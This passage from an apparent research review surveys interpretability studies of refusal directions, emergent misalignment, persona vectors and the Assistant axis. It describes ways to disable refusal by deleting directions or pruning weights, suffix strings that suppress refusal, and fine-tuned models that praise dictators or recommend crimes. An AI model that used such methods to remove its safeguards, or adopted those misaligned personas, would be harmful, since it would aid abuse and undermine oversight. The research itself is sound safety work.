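Arditi and colleagues found the original refusal direction by comparing harmful requests, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which they mostly answered. The researchers acknowledged that the direction could therefore represent refusal, harm or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

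Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier position. They report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, though adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions' effects apart, they asked after each request whether it could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

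That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction that only makes negative words more likely would also produce "No". The test on a harmful request is more informative, because the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly". A reader objected, on the forum post that accompanied *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal" describes the direction's function, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal.

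Measurements of harmfulness at the end of an instruction can also easily mislead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along a harm direction at that position depended on which token ended the instruction. A correlation at that position could therefore reflect how people phrase harmful requests. The steering test is less vulnerable to this because it changed the models' answers to a question about harm.

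Harmfulness may not have a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Similarly, *harmfulness directions in olmo* followed Olmo 3 7B through training and found that the directions for different kinds of harm shared a structured space but never merged into one. *HARC* (2026) describes a defense that responds to the separation between harm and refusal by fine-tuning the model to couple the two directions, so that recognizing harm is more likely to lead to refusal.

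### Asking for clarification instead of answering

Refusal might be unusually simple because developers train it deliberately. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a similar direction in Llama-3.3-70B for a less obvious behavior, asking for clarification instead of answering. He gave the model 100 ordinary requests with a slightly inappropriate tone or emphasis, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, and it asked for clarification in 42 cases.

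A probe on the larger model's activations just before the reply predicted which behavior the model would show with an accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. A probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the replies, reached 0.72, so some of the accuracy came from the requests themselves, presumably because some were more ambiguous than others. The larger model's activations therefore contained further information about its own behavior, or perhaps represented the ambiguity in more detail.

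Jalal-Kamali next computed a difference-in-means direction from half the requests and steered the model on the other half. The rate of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% at the strongest negative setting to 40% without steering and 86% at the strongest positive setting. The replies remained fluent even at the extreme settings, where the steering vector was about as large as a typical activation at that layer.

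He then deleted the direction at every layer and repeated the experiment with the two halves of the data swapped. A panel of six language models labeled the replies.

| Clarifying questions in 50 replies | No deletion | Fitted direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Deleting the random direction changed the wording of most replies but hardly affected how often the model asked for clarification. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the method found much the same direction twice. These results are good evidence that this direction controls the behavior and fairly good evidence that the behavior requires it, although the model still asked some clarifying questions with the direction deleted. The experiment covers one behavior in one model and does not test whether deleting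 the direction damaged other abilities.

### What control implies about location

It is tempting to conclude that if one direction controls a behavior, the behavior is localized there. That inference needs four premises:

1. Changing the activations along the direction changes the behavior on new inputs.
2. The model uses that direction when it produces the behavior without intervention.
3. No other part of the network can do the same job.
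4. The computation that determines when the behavior should occur is located there too.

The experiments firmly support the claim that these directions control behavior. They also give reasonable support to the claim that models use them, since deleting a direction reduced behavior that had occurred naturally. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues also found that a string of text that stopped the model from refusing nearly eliminated the signal along the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not.

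The claim that nothing else can produce refusals has much weaker support. Models still refused after losing particular heads, and Llama-2 often still refused after losing the direction itself. The independent directions in Gemma are also evidence against the claim. If this were the only problem, one could still say that refusal was localized in a small subspace instead of a single direction.

The last premise matters most because dispositions are conditional. Let s = r·h be the dot product of the refusal direction r and the activation h. Earlier layers compute s from the request, and later layers use it to produce a reply. Steering replaces s with s + α, and deletion sets s to zero, whatever the request was. Both interventions override the earlier computation, so neither can show where that computation takes place.

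A direction can therefore be a control point for a behavior, where changing a value changes the behavior, without being its implementation. The implementation includes everything that makes the behavior occur under the right conditions. Similarly, cutting the wire to a fire alarm's bell silences the bell, and running a current through the wire makes it ring, but the wire does not detect smoke. The yoga request shows this separation, since adding the direction produced a refusal when nothing in the request called for one.

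On this rival reading, the refusal direction carries a decision that the model reaches by recognizing many kinds of harm elsewhere. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B by looking for earlier features that influence the direction. They computed how much a small change at layer 5 would alter the reading s at layer 15:

g = ∂s / ∂h(5)

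They then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely their directions matched g, and added the top ones to the activations for harmless requests. The relevant features depended on the topic. Adding a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, citing dangerous pathogens, and adding one for scams made it refuse a question about getting paid by a client, citing fraud. Adding the refusal direction itself usually produced more generic objections.

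This fits the rival reading well, but the study used one small model, an arbitrarily chosen layer (layer 5), and three requests that the researchers had written to be borderline. The reasons given in the refusals are weak evidence, because a model may write a justification after it has begun to refuse. The stronger evidence is that adding features for particular topics caused refusals at all. Attention patterns in Qwen 1.8B are also consistent with the rival reading, since the heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction normally attended to the content of the instruction.

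The direction is better described as an intermediate signal than a late one, with recognition before it and further conditions after it. The selected directions sometimes came from the first third of the network, and Arditi and colleagues had excluded the final layers in advance. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a compliant persona nearly eliminated refusal, and that adding the refusal direction restored some of it only in later layers.

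The rival reading also explains why training can change whether a model refuses harmful requests without changing whether it recognizes them. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left their internal signal for harmfulness largely unchanged. Clarifying questions may work the same way, but Jalal-Kamali did not trace the inputs to their direction. If that direction carries only the result of judging a request ambiguous, an engineer could delete it without affecting the judgment.

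## Traits as directions for the character being played

The refusal direction controls one behavior, but some directions appear to control many, as if they set which character the model plays. The first evidence for them came by accident in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

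Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that follows training on narrow bad data. If every disposition had its own mechanism, training on insecure code should have changed only how the model writes code. Other behaviors changed too, including what the model said about dictators, who never appeared in the training data, so these behaviors may depend on a shared variable. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that coding examples cannot plausibly have taught the model malicious opinions about politics or dinner guests, so it must already have been able to produce them. They call directions that give access to such repertoires "gateway features". Like the refusal direction, a gateway could be compact and control these traits without implementing them.

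### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a variable in GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. Fine-tuning on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model, even though it supplies only a score for each answer. The researchers took this as a hint that training drew on a representation the model already had.

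They then trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features. For each feature they computed

Δ = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activation had increased, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

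The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and on jailbreaks in chat logs that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The feature is therefore readable and sufficient, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because subtracting a feature can do more than delete it, as can reversing the sign of an entity neuron.

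Retraining the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. One would expect this if a single change had affected many behaviors. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the broad misbehavior without fully undoing the habit of writing insecure code.

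A single variable is still not enough to describe the character being played. The toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of misbehavior, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. The study compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the topic. Of the 126 features selected for steering, 25 produced coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35%. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most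 almost never had this effect.

The feature that caused the most misalignment was not always the best one to subtract to stop it. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting that feature did not restore good behavior across the training fields. A feature can evidently be enough to cause misalignment even if a particular misaligned model does not depend on it.

To find out where these features might have come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and mocking or ironic prose on many subjects. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts mostly made the models incoherent. But when a language model used the same texts as seeds to write question-answer pairs, fine-tuning on the pairs led Gemma 3 to give misaligned answers up to 10.4% of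 the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs seeded from random documents.

One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. Nadaf found a shared persona subspace in a model before any misaligned fine-tuning, which fits this interpretation. But the link to villain stories is only a correlation, because nobody retrained a model without those documents. The documents also came from a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

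### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues had to interpret their features after finding them, whereas Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) started from a description of a trait and extracted a "persona vector" for it. Their automated procedure turns the description into instructions that call for the trait and instructions that call for its opposite. The model answers questions under both, and another model discards answers that do not follow the instructions. The procedure then averages the activations over each answer's tokens and takes the difference between the means of the two sets of answers as the persona vector.

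According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and later for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. They used the vectors to predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. But the traits tended to shift together during fine-tuning, which casts some doubt on the view that each vector isolates a single trait.

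*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, steering amplified 28 traits that were not strong by default. Another 24 already scored at least 70 out of 100 and rose little. These included all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. Because these 24 traits had so little room to rise, their scores cannot show whether a direction carries the default traits. Deleting the vectors would be a better test.

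A model may also have a direction that the extraction procedure fails to find. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the evil answers that the procedure needs, so there was nothing to average. But a vector taken from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model.

Developers can also use persona vectors during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would encourage that trait. The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Developers remove the vector before using the model. Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

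Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* why such scores are poor evidence of specificity. When they used the hallucination vector in Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%, but refusal changed far more than hallucination did. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell from above 96% to 77.3%.

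The side effect was welcome in this case, but it may partly reflect the training data. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have reduced refusals, and the vector may have counteracted that. Tang and colleagues also ran each setting only once. Still, the results show that an intervention can leave general knowledge intact while substantially changing another disposition.

### Whether misaligned models converge

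If narrow training changes a variable the model already has, models trained on different bad data should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this by extracting a difference-in-means direction from each of several misaligned models. The cosine similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the models also share components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the outputs of 368 attention heads into the original model, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads appeared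 in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

| Misaligned answers | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

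The test used only nine prompts, but the effect was large in two of the three models. The result is some of the best evidence that a few components account for much of a broad disposition. Still, a substantial share of the misalignment remained, especially in the medical model.

The three datasets all consist of advice, so their similar effects might reflect their similar format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more varied data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Deleting the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while deleting the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%.

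Some of the low similarity could be an artifact, because models trained on code-formatted data tended to be less misaligned, which makes a direction harder to estimate. The directions may also capture differences in style. But a poor estimate would not easily explain why deleting the direction more than tripled misalignment. The convergence Soligo and colleagues found seems to hold among similar datasets, not for emergent misalignment in general.

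Results from a larger collection of models are also evidence against the idea that misalignment varies along a single scale. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned models with the two models they came from and found that the size and direction of the changes varied across both models and categories of misbehavior.

### The Assistant axis

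In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of traits. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. They then looked for the directions along which the averages differed most. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters.

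The most important direction ran from fantastical characters to characters like the helpful Assistant, the model's default persona. The Assistant lay near one end of this direction and closer to the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the mean activation for the default persona minus the mean activation over the roles. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on other identities, and steering toward it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona.

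The axis seems to exist to some extent before chat training. Lu and colleagues added the same vector to base models, which had not been trained as assistants. With the vector added, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" more often described a therapist or consultant and less often described a religious purpose.

To keep a model in character, the researchers used a form of steering that depends on the activation:

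h′ = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum reading. If τ is 3 and the current reading v·h is 2.2, the operation adds 0.8v. If the reading is already 3.5, nothing changes. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same evaluations, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

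The axis can control harmful behavior without representing harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on it, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A low reading shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character it has adopted. Keeping the model near the Assistant may therefore prevent a demon's malice only by keeping the model from playing either role.

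### Blocking the features during training

Steering a finished model cannot show whether training needed a particular feature to produce misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by making certain features costly to change. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice and selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause and suppress misalignment. They then trained new models with an added penalty:

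total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training, z₀ is its activation in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This form applies to features whose activation rises with misalignment. For features whose activation falls, z and z₀ swap places.

The same 20 features worked in all six fields the researchers tested, although they came from financial advice alone. On average, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give bad advice in the field they were trained on, with a relative drop of only about 4%. The spread of this habit to other subjects therefore depended much more heavily on these features than the habit itself did.

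After more epochs of training (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Copying the original model's activations into the blocked layer while the model wrote its answers eliminated the misbehavior, so the signal for it was still passing through that layer. A new search of that layer found other features that could steer the model, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. The original 20 features were apparently the easiest route to broad misalignment but not the only one, much as models often have more than one way to retrieve a fact.

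### A character or its traits

These findings fit two accounts of what a persona direction does. It might act on a mechanism for one trait, such as malice, or it might carry information about who is speaking, which the rest of the network uses to predict what such a speaker would say. If the second account is right, traits that belong to the same character should appear together even if their directions do not overlap.

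Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this by inventing characters. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone did not lead the model to discourage friendships, but after further fine-tuning on only the duck style, it began urging users to let their friendships fade. The same fine-tuning did not have this effect without the documents. Across three characters and two models, the untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. When the researchers trained Qwen on similar but different behaviors, the untrained trait appeared in at most 10%.

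Steering had the same effect without the second round of fine-tuning. Adding a vector for the duck style made the model discourage friendships in up to 70% of answers. To test whether this happened because the two traits' vectors overlap, Hahm and colleagues deleted the part of the duck vector that lay along the vector for discouraging friendships. The unwanted trait still appeared in up to 60% of answers, and the corresponding figures for the other two characters were 70% and 80%. Most likely, later layers used what the model had learned about the character to produce one trait from a signal for the other.

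These are the highest rates across many combinations of layer and steering strength, and a trait may involve more than the one direction the researchers removed. They also created the associations deliberately, so the experiment shows that such couplings can form but doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary models. Couplings can also extend beyond a single character. When one set of documents linked the duck style to discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky, training on the duck style also led the model to recommend whisky.

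Beckmann and Butlin describe further evidence that a model uses the same representations for different characters. One direction tracks how much the model prefers a task. For the default Assistant, its value is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but for an evil persona it is high for phishing. The model seems to represent both characters' preferences along this direction, so deleting it might disrupt the Assistant's preferences as well as the evil persona's.

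Traits can be separated, though. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous had a much smaller effect on carelessness, even though the vectors for the two traits had a correlation of 0.60. Hahm and colleagues also trained their model to unlearn the unwanted trait before fine-tuning it on the wanted one. The unwanted trait then stayed at 0%, and the model still learned the wanted one. However, they had to know which trait to unlearn, and they did not test whether it would return under a new prompt or further training.

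A model with emergent misalignment plays an evil character more on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of several hundred prompts lay from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. In a separate comparison, they found no consistent relationship with distance in models they had simply told to be evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

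This rules out a persona variable that fine-tuning fixes at one value for every prompt, but fine-tuning could still shift a variable that each prompt then helps to set. The Assistant axis behaves somewhat like this, since the content of a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's reply fell along it. Such a variable would help researchers read and control a model's character but, like the refusal direction, would not contain the computation that sets its value.

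Controlling which character a model plays also does little to remove an unwanted trait that belongs to the Assistant itself. In base models, steering toward the Assistant increased self-descriptions such as "friendly" and "helpful". If a model flatters users because it is playing a friendly assistant, steering it further toward that character may not reduce the flattery.

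## What small weight changes show about where a behavior is implemented

Steering affects a model only while an engineer keeps adding the vector, whereas training changes the weights themselves. A very small weight change can sometimes give a model a new disposition or remove one. But comparably small changes can also improve a model's mathematics or teach it a new fact, so their size may mostly reflect how much the model could already do. A small change therefore doesn't establish that the disposition is equally small or that it lies wherever the weights changed.

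### The arithmetic of a low-rank update

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into the output Wx. The simplest change to W is a rank-one update uvᵀ, the form that ROME's edits take. The output then becomes

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u

Here v works as a detector, because v·x is large when the input x points the same way as v, and u is the direction the update adds to the output in response. Suppose v = (1, 0, −1) and u = (0, 2). For the input (3, 5, 1), v·x is 2, so the update adds (0, 4) to the output. For (3, 5, 3), v·x is 0, so the update adds nothing. In principle a disposition could take this form, with v detecting that a user would enjoy undeserved praise and u adding a signal to provide it.

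A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. The vectors u and v together contain 8,192, or about 0.05% as many. An update of rank r is a sum of r such products, so it needs r times as many numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune models, freezes the original weights and trains only such updates, called adapters. The total can still be large because engineers usually attach adapters to many matrices. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the minimum for Llama 3 8B at about 3 million numbers, even at rank one.

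Training may not produce a detector, even though the equation allows for one. If v·x is about 2 for every input the matrix receives, the update always adds about 2u, which is essentially the same as steering with a fixed vector.

### Safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early attempt to find a disposition in the weights of a finished model. They looked for the weights that make Llama 2 chat models refuse harmful requests, and scored each weight w by

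score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

averaged over many examples. L is the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds a given reply, so the score estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary instructions.

Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but it also reduced average accuracy on six language tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Many of those weights evidently contributed to other abilities too. Wei and colleagues therefore selected only the weights that scored highly for refusal but not for ordinary answers. Deleting these, less than 3% of all weights, made the model comply with nearly every harmful request while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

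They also separated refusal from other abilities by direction. For each matrix, they found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and those that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then subtracted

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW

where Πₛ projects onto the directions for refusal, Πᵤ projects onto those for ordinary answers, and I is the identity matrix. The result contains only outputs at right angles to the directions for ordinary answers. Subtracting fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough to disable most refusals. In one example, 71% of harmful requests succeeded without any special attack, and accuracy stayed at 0.58.

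These results are evidence that the selected parts were necessary for refusal and fairly specific to it. The evidence is stronger for directions than for single weights. Guessing would score about 0.38 on the six tests, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 is a considerable loss. Wei and colleagues also counted a request as successful whenever the reply lacked typical refusal phrases, which a badly damaged model might also omit.

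Fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions is known to weaken refusal. If refusal were located in these weights, freezing them should prevent this. The researchers tested this by freezing the weights most important for safety while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions.

| Harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
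|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% frozen | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% frozen | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing these weights helped against very brief fine-tuning but hardly at all against fine-tuning on 100 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. New pathways may not even be necessary, because the effect of frozen weights still depends on their inputs, which training can change. In either case, the model needed these weights to refuse, but keeping them intact was not enough to preserve the disposition.

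### Misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Small updates can also add a disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues (2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025) with showing that a single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated Turner's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training one such adapter on risky financial advice and then asking the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The misalignment appeared again, so an update this small is enough to produce it. The adapter did not noticeably change how the model handled harmful requests, which suggests that it had not simply disabled refusal.

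Other parts of the original account held up less well. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter changes direction sharply during training, as if training had suddenly found the right direction. Rao and colleagues measured this by comparing the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. They saw one sharp turn, around step 200 of the first training phase, but none when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. Across their experiments, sharp turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behavior.

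Retraining on only 40 examples of good advice also seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and even to protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparently rapid improvement disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Some of what a small update changes may therefore be superficial, such as the length of answers.

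Updates from different narrow tasks may also overlap. Arturi and colleagues (2025), whose work Nadaf cites, describe parameter subspaces shared by emergently misaligned models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. The changes fine-tuning caused on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the changes it caused on prompts used to test for broad misalignment.

We would expect this overlap if the tasks all changed the same persona variable, but also if fine-tuning a given model tended to change the same weights whatever the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare the misaligned updates with updates from harmless tasks. Research on reinforcement learning gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously.

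### The subnetwork that reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two further experiments, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. These models ended up with almost the same weights as the models from the first training and were at least as accurate.

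The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in every layer, so the updates were sparse but not localized. They were also close to full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum. A sparse update can have full rank. For example, a diagonal matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs only 4,096 nonzero entries, about 0.02% of the total, to act on every direction in the space.

Later work disputed how much of the sparsity was real. Models usually run on weights in bfloat16, a number format with limited precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by only about 0.000003. The rounded weight therefore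 stays the same, even though about 99% of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step.

Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes can add up. In a model with 30 billion parameters, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same after an update. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that raising the learning rate, which makes every step larger, eliminated most of the sparsity. They call the sparsity a "surface artifact", but they also found that reinforcement learning left far more of the rounded weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did.

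Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because training also favors certain weights. They compared five models that others had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, of the weights that changed in at least one of two models, about 58% changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Which weights changed seemed to depend more on the starting model than on what it was learning.

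This only somewhat weakens the case that misalignment is located in shared subspaces. Experiments on emergent misalignment mostly use supervised fine-tuning, which Zhu and colleagues found favors different weights.

Training also seems to change fewer weights when the model already tends to produce the desired text. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. In a model that had learned from less familiar answers, a method they class as reinforcement learning left only 7.7% unchanged.

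### The argument from a system prompt

A small weight update can produce a behavior even if the behavior's implementation is not small. Suppose an engineer adds "Praise the user's work, whatever its quality" to a model's system prompt. The model begins to flatter, but none of its weights have changed. Judged by the size of the weight update, the implementation of flattery would have size zero, even though the model uses its weights to produce the flattery.

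The prompt works because the model can already follow instructions, recognize what a user is proud of and phrase a compliment. It only selects one of the many behaviors that these abilities make possible. A small weight update may do the same, changing which behavior the model produces while relying on abilities it already had.

One might object that a prompt is too different from a weight update for this comparison to be fair. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the two can be mathematically equivalent. Let a be the vector that an attention layer passes to the following MLP at one token when there is no prompt, and let δ be what the prompt adds to that vector. In the simplest version of the theorem, the update to the MLP's first weight matrix W is

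ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

which has rank one. Multiplying the new matrix by a gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), exactly what the layer would have computed with the prompt in place. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a rank-one update and tests the theory in transformers with several layers.

Each token needs its own update, so no single fixed change to the weights reproduces a prompt's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated that effect with a fixed update, but they tested this only in a one-layer transformer that predicted the values of linear functions. The model also does not compute any of these updates itself.

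Still, the theorem shows that an update's rank reveals little about the mechanism behind it. For a single nonzero input, a rank-one update can produce any change in a matrix's output. Even if the vector δ results from a great deal of computation, including everything the model did to interpret the prompt, the equivalent update still has rank one.

### Harmless skills and new facts

The inference would be sounder if more complicated behaviors required larger updates. To test this, researchers would need to find the smallest update sufficient for a harmful disposition, a harmless behavior, a complex skill and a new fact, using the same model and training method. An unusually small update for the disposition would be some evidence that it was unusually compact, but if all four needed similarly small updates, their size would not be evidence of anything particular to dispositions.

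No study described here makes the full comparison, but there is evidence on harmless skills and on facts. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at mathematics by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91%, but the paper elsewhere lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, which would make the gain much smaller. On a harder test, training the 13 parameters raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% after training all 7.6 billion of the model's parameters.

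A 26-byte update can hardly contain mathematical reasoning. It holds 208 bits, about as much information as a 12-token prompt can hold with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, which one would expect if the update redirected existing abilities but not if it contained the skill.

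Training only a few parameters can still change many layers of the network. The method changes matrices in many layers by recombining each matrix's main directions, and it lets several matrices share the same trained numbers. The size of the update needed also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, 13 numbers raised accuracy on the word problems only to 83%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Comparing update sizes for a disposition learned by one method and a skill learned by the other would therefore be misleading.

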